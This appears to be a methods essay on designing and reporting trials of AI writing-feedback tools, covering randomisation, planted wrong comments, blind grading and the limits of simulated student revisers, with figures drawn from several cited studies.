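In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026), students could discuss their essays with a model, and about 20% chose to spend extra time doing so. The share of correct essays rose from 43% to 72% after these conversations, but the model that gave the feedback also decided which essays were correct. Because the students had volunteered and there was no comparable group without the conversations, we can't tell how many would have corrected their essays anyway.

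A better way to study people who want feedback is to randomise them after they ask for it. When students click a button to request comments, the system could send the comments immediately to half of them and to the other half only after they have revised alone. Nearly everyone in the trial wants the feedback, so the estimated effect is diluted much less, and everyone gets the feedback eventually. The results would apply only to students who ask for feedback.

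Researchers can also estimate the effect on students who used the critique by dividing the average effect on all students by the share who used it. If the average effect is 0.2 and half of the students used the critique, the estimate is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. This works only if the critique had no effect on students who didn't use it. A student who saw a list of 15 faults and gave up would break that assumption.

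### Planting wrong comments

To measure how often people accept wrong comments in ordinary use, researchers must have an expert check every comment. If 200 students each get eight comments and one in twenty is wrong, the expert must read 1,600 comments to find about 80 wrong ones. An acceptance rate based on 80 comments has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Planting two wrong comments in each set of eight would give 400 and reduce the margin to about 5 points. Both margins would be somewhat larger because one student's decisions tend to be alike.

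If the researchers also know which of the other comments are sound, the same experiment measures over-trust and under-use together.

Tao and colleagues' experiment is the best model, but a few details could be improved. They showed the eight suggestions in a fixed order, partly so that students could compare their decisions in class. The first two were sound and the last was flawed, so tiredness could affect decisions about sound and flawed suggestions differently. That could distort the measure of how well each group told good suggestions from bad ones. Shuffling the order for each student would prevent this. The fixed order doesn't undermine the comparison between students who gave reasons and those who didn't, because both groups saw the same order.

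Comments meant to be sound need checking as carefully as those meant to be flawed. All five faulty items in Tao and colleagues' check were among the 76 suggestions that were supposed to be sound. A perfect judge might have accepted only about 93% of those suggestions, so students under-used sound advice somewhat less than their acceptance rates of 81% and 86% suggest. To establish that a comment would also improve the draft, researchers could have someone apply it and ask raters which version is better. They would have to do this for each draft unless everyone revised the same one, in which case nobody would be working on their own text.

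Planted errors shouldn't go into the arm that measures the quality gain, because that arm would then be testing a critic the researchers had deliberately made worse. A separate group can get the comments with planted errors, and the researchers should tell its members afterwards which comments were wrong so that nobody goes on citing an invented theory.

### Who judges the revised text

When the critic and the grader use the same rubric, a student can raise her score by doing what the critic asked without improving the essay much. One of the economics rubrics in Lu and colleagues' trial required students to call the two kinds of milk "substitutes in consumption". A student had written only "substitutes", and the assistant added a hint asking what kind of substitutes they were. She could meet the requirement by adding two words, though she may understand the market no better than before. A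 grader with a different rubric might give both drafts the same score.

Using the same model to give advice and judge the texts, as Lu and colleagues did, adds the risk that it prefers texts that follow its own advice. They point out that assistants approved 88.7% of GPT-4o's judgments rather than correcting them. The assistants they interviewed said they made up their own minds before checking the model's judgment, but this isn't the same as having them mark the essays without the model.

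The best protection is to use human raters who don't know which essays had a critique. They should see the final texts in random order, without the comments, and at least some of them should judge which of two essays is better without using a rubric. This takes a lot of time. Lu and colleagues' expert needed more than 13 hours for 60 essays, so a trial with 400 students per arm would need over 170 hours from each rater.

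A cheaper option is to have a model score every essay and people score a random sample from each arm. Suppose the model's scores show a gain of 5 points, but the sample shows that they were 3 points too high in the critique arm and 1 point too high in the unaided arm. The corrected gain is 3 points, because 2 of the 5 points came from the difference in scoring error. A single agreement rate for both arms would not reveal this problem, because the model could be right equally often in each arm but err in different directions.

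Even blind raters may be swayed by length, and critiques tend to make texts longer, so it helps to measure an outcome that nobody grades for the trial. For the résumé checker, that outcome was hiring, since the employers had no stake in whether the checker worked. For code, researchers can run tests that neither the critic nor the developer has seen, or count the bugs that users report later. For essays, the best option is probably a new assignment written without help, although it measures the writer's skill rather than the quality of the revised text.

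### Using models in place of people

Trials like this are slow, so researchers often use a model as the reviser. Chu and colleagues did this to test FeedEval, their system for rating feedback on school essays. GPT-5.1 wrote eight versions of the feedback for each aspect of an essay, and FeedEval picked the best and the worst. A very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then revised the essays with each kind. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the one revised with the better-rated feedback 70.3% of the time.

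This is reasonable evidence that FeedEval can distinguish good feedback from bad, at least for that reviser. But the contrast was extreme, since the same experts rated the better feedback 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness and the worse feedback 1.30. Given that gap, it is surprising that the worse feedback still won nearly a third of the comparisons. There was also no version revised without feedback, so some of the difference may come from bad feedback making essays worse. Chu and colleagues write that validation with real students is "ultimately necessary".

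They chose a small model because, like a learner, it writes less well than a large one. But a student and a small model can write badly for different reasons. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), which is about predicting the difficulty of test questions, cautions that degrading a model's output is not enough to show that it behaves like a student.

### Checks against real students

Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, compared simulated revisers with real ones. They used 363 essays from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, each with comments from three classmates and the student's own revision, to train two models, based on Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, to revise as the students had. They then trained a critic in a loop. The critic wrote several comments on an essay, a simulated student revised the essay separately with each comment, and GPT-4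 graded the revisions with the course rubric. They trained the critic to favor the comment that led to the best revision over the one that led to the worst.

To check how realistic the simulated students were, one person counted the changes in ten essays. Real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the feedback, while simulated students averaged between 1.1 and 3.6, depending on the model and its randomness setting. Real students' revisions also got better grades. The sample is tiny, but the simulated students did not closely match the real ones.

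The critic also adapted to the simulated student it trained with. When that student made few edits, the critic learned to offer more solutions and more comments on small parts of the text, which the student could act on. Real students who never open their feedback, or who have an evening to rewrite an argument, might need quite different comments. Nair and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the critic mainly on the simulated student they hadn't used in training.

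In that test, essays revised with GPT-4's comments scored 77.0 out of 100, compared with 79.4 for comments from a model that imitated the classmates and 80.0 for the best version of the new critic. These differences are small compared with GPT-4's typical grading error of about 29 points. Nair and colleagues report that its grades closely matched the instructors', but the mean squared error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the square root of 0.082 is 0.29. Averaging over many essays reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a grader's preference for the kind of text that a particular critic encourages. No real student received the new critic's comments, and Nair and colleagues strongly advise against using the simulations as a substitute for real students.

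Do and colleagues tested whether simulated students respond to the content of feedback. They told seven models to play a student who had answered a mathematics problem incorrectly, then gave them one of the three kinds of feedback described above. A student should usually need feedback on the actual misunderstanding to find the right answer. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, corrected arithmetic answers 96% of the time with that feedback, 94% with feedback on a different misunderstanding and 93% when told only that the answer was wrong. Across all the models, the gap between the correction rate with relevant feedback and the average rate with the other two kinds was never more than 14 percentage points. After being told that the answer was wrong, the models seem to have solved the problem again using their existing knowledge.

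In a test with such a reviser, a useless critique would look almost as good as an excellent one. The test would also reveal little about over-trust or under-use, because the reviser reaches the right answer regardless of the critique. The effect may be weaker for essays, which have no single right answer.

Further training made a small model more selective, widening the gap by up to 56 points. But the training examples came from GPT-4o-mini's judgments of how a student with a misconception should respond, and no real students were involved. Students in Tao and colleagues' study accepted most of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons, so a perfectly selective simulated student could be just as unrealistic as a gullible one.

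*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict 321 Japanese high-school students' ratings of feedback on biology questions. Without any information about the students, GPT-5 predicted fairly well which types of feedback they would rate higher on average (a rank correlation of 0.64). For individual students, the correlations were mostly around 0.1, and the highest was 0.48, from a model that had seen examples of the student's other ratings. The models also overrated feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols. Because the study compared ratings, it doesn't show how well a model would predict what a student does with her draft.

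*StudentSim* (2026) describes simulators trained on the records of individual learners, and leaves it to controlled studies with real students to test how closely the simulators match a student's behaviour after guidance. One such study would test the same four or five critics with both human and simulated revisers, then check whether the two groups rank the critics in the same order. Until somebody does this, simulated revisers seem most useful for weeding out bad critics before a trial with people.

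A simulated reviser never skips a comment or runs out of time, so a developer who tests only on models won't find out how much good feedback people would leave unused.

### What to report

Five figures would let readers judge most trials of this kind:

- Engagement: the share of everyone assigned a critique who opened it, and the share in each arm who changed their text.
- Uptake by correctness: the acceptance rates for sound and flawed comments separately, with a definition of acceptance and a note on who decided which comments were sound.
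- Depth of revision: the share of changes in each arm that were substantive, and how often the coders agreed.
- Gain over the unaided arm: the difference in final quality, counting everyone, with its 95% interval and a description of the judge.
- Time spent: how long people in each arm took, including time spent on comments they rejected.

Researchers often leave out time, though it can change whether a tool seems worth using. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who had to give reasons caught many more flawed suggestions, but they were slower. Excluding those who accepted everything, their median time for the eight suggestions was 297 seconds, against 121 seconds for students who only had to choose, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. That matters little for one essay, but at that rate a developer who gets 40 review comments a day would spend about 15 more minutes on them.

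Revision time also affects how to interpret the gain. If people with a critique revise for 30 minutes and people without one stop after 20, the extra ten minutes may explain some of the improvement. Giving both groups the same fixed time removes that difference, but it hides a real benefit if the critique works by persuading people to keep going. Researchers could let everyone take as long as they like and report the minutes next to the gain. If the budget allows, they could add a group that revises without a critique for the full 30 minutes.
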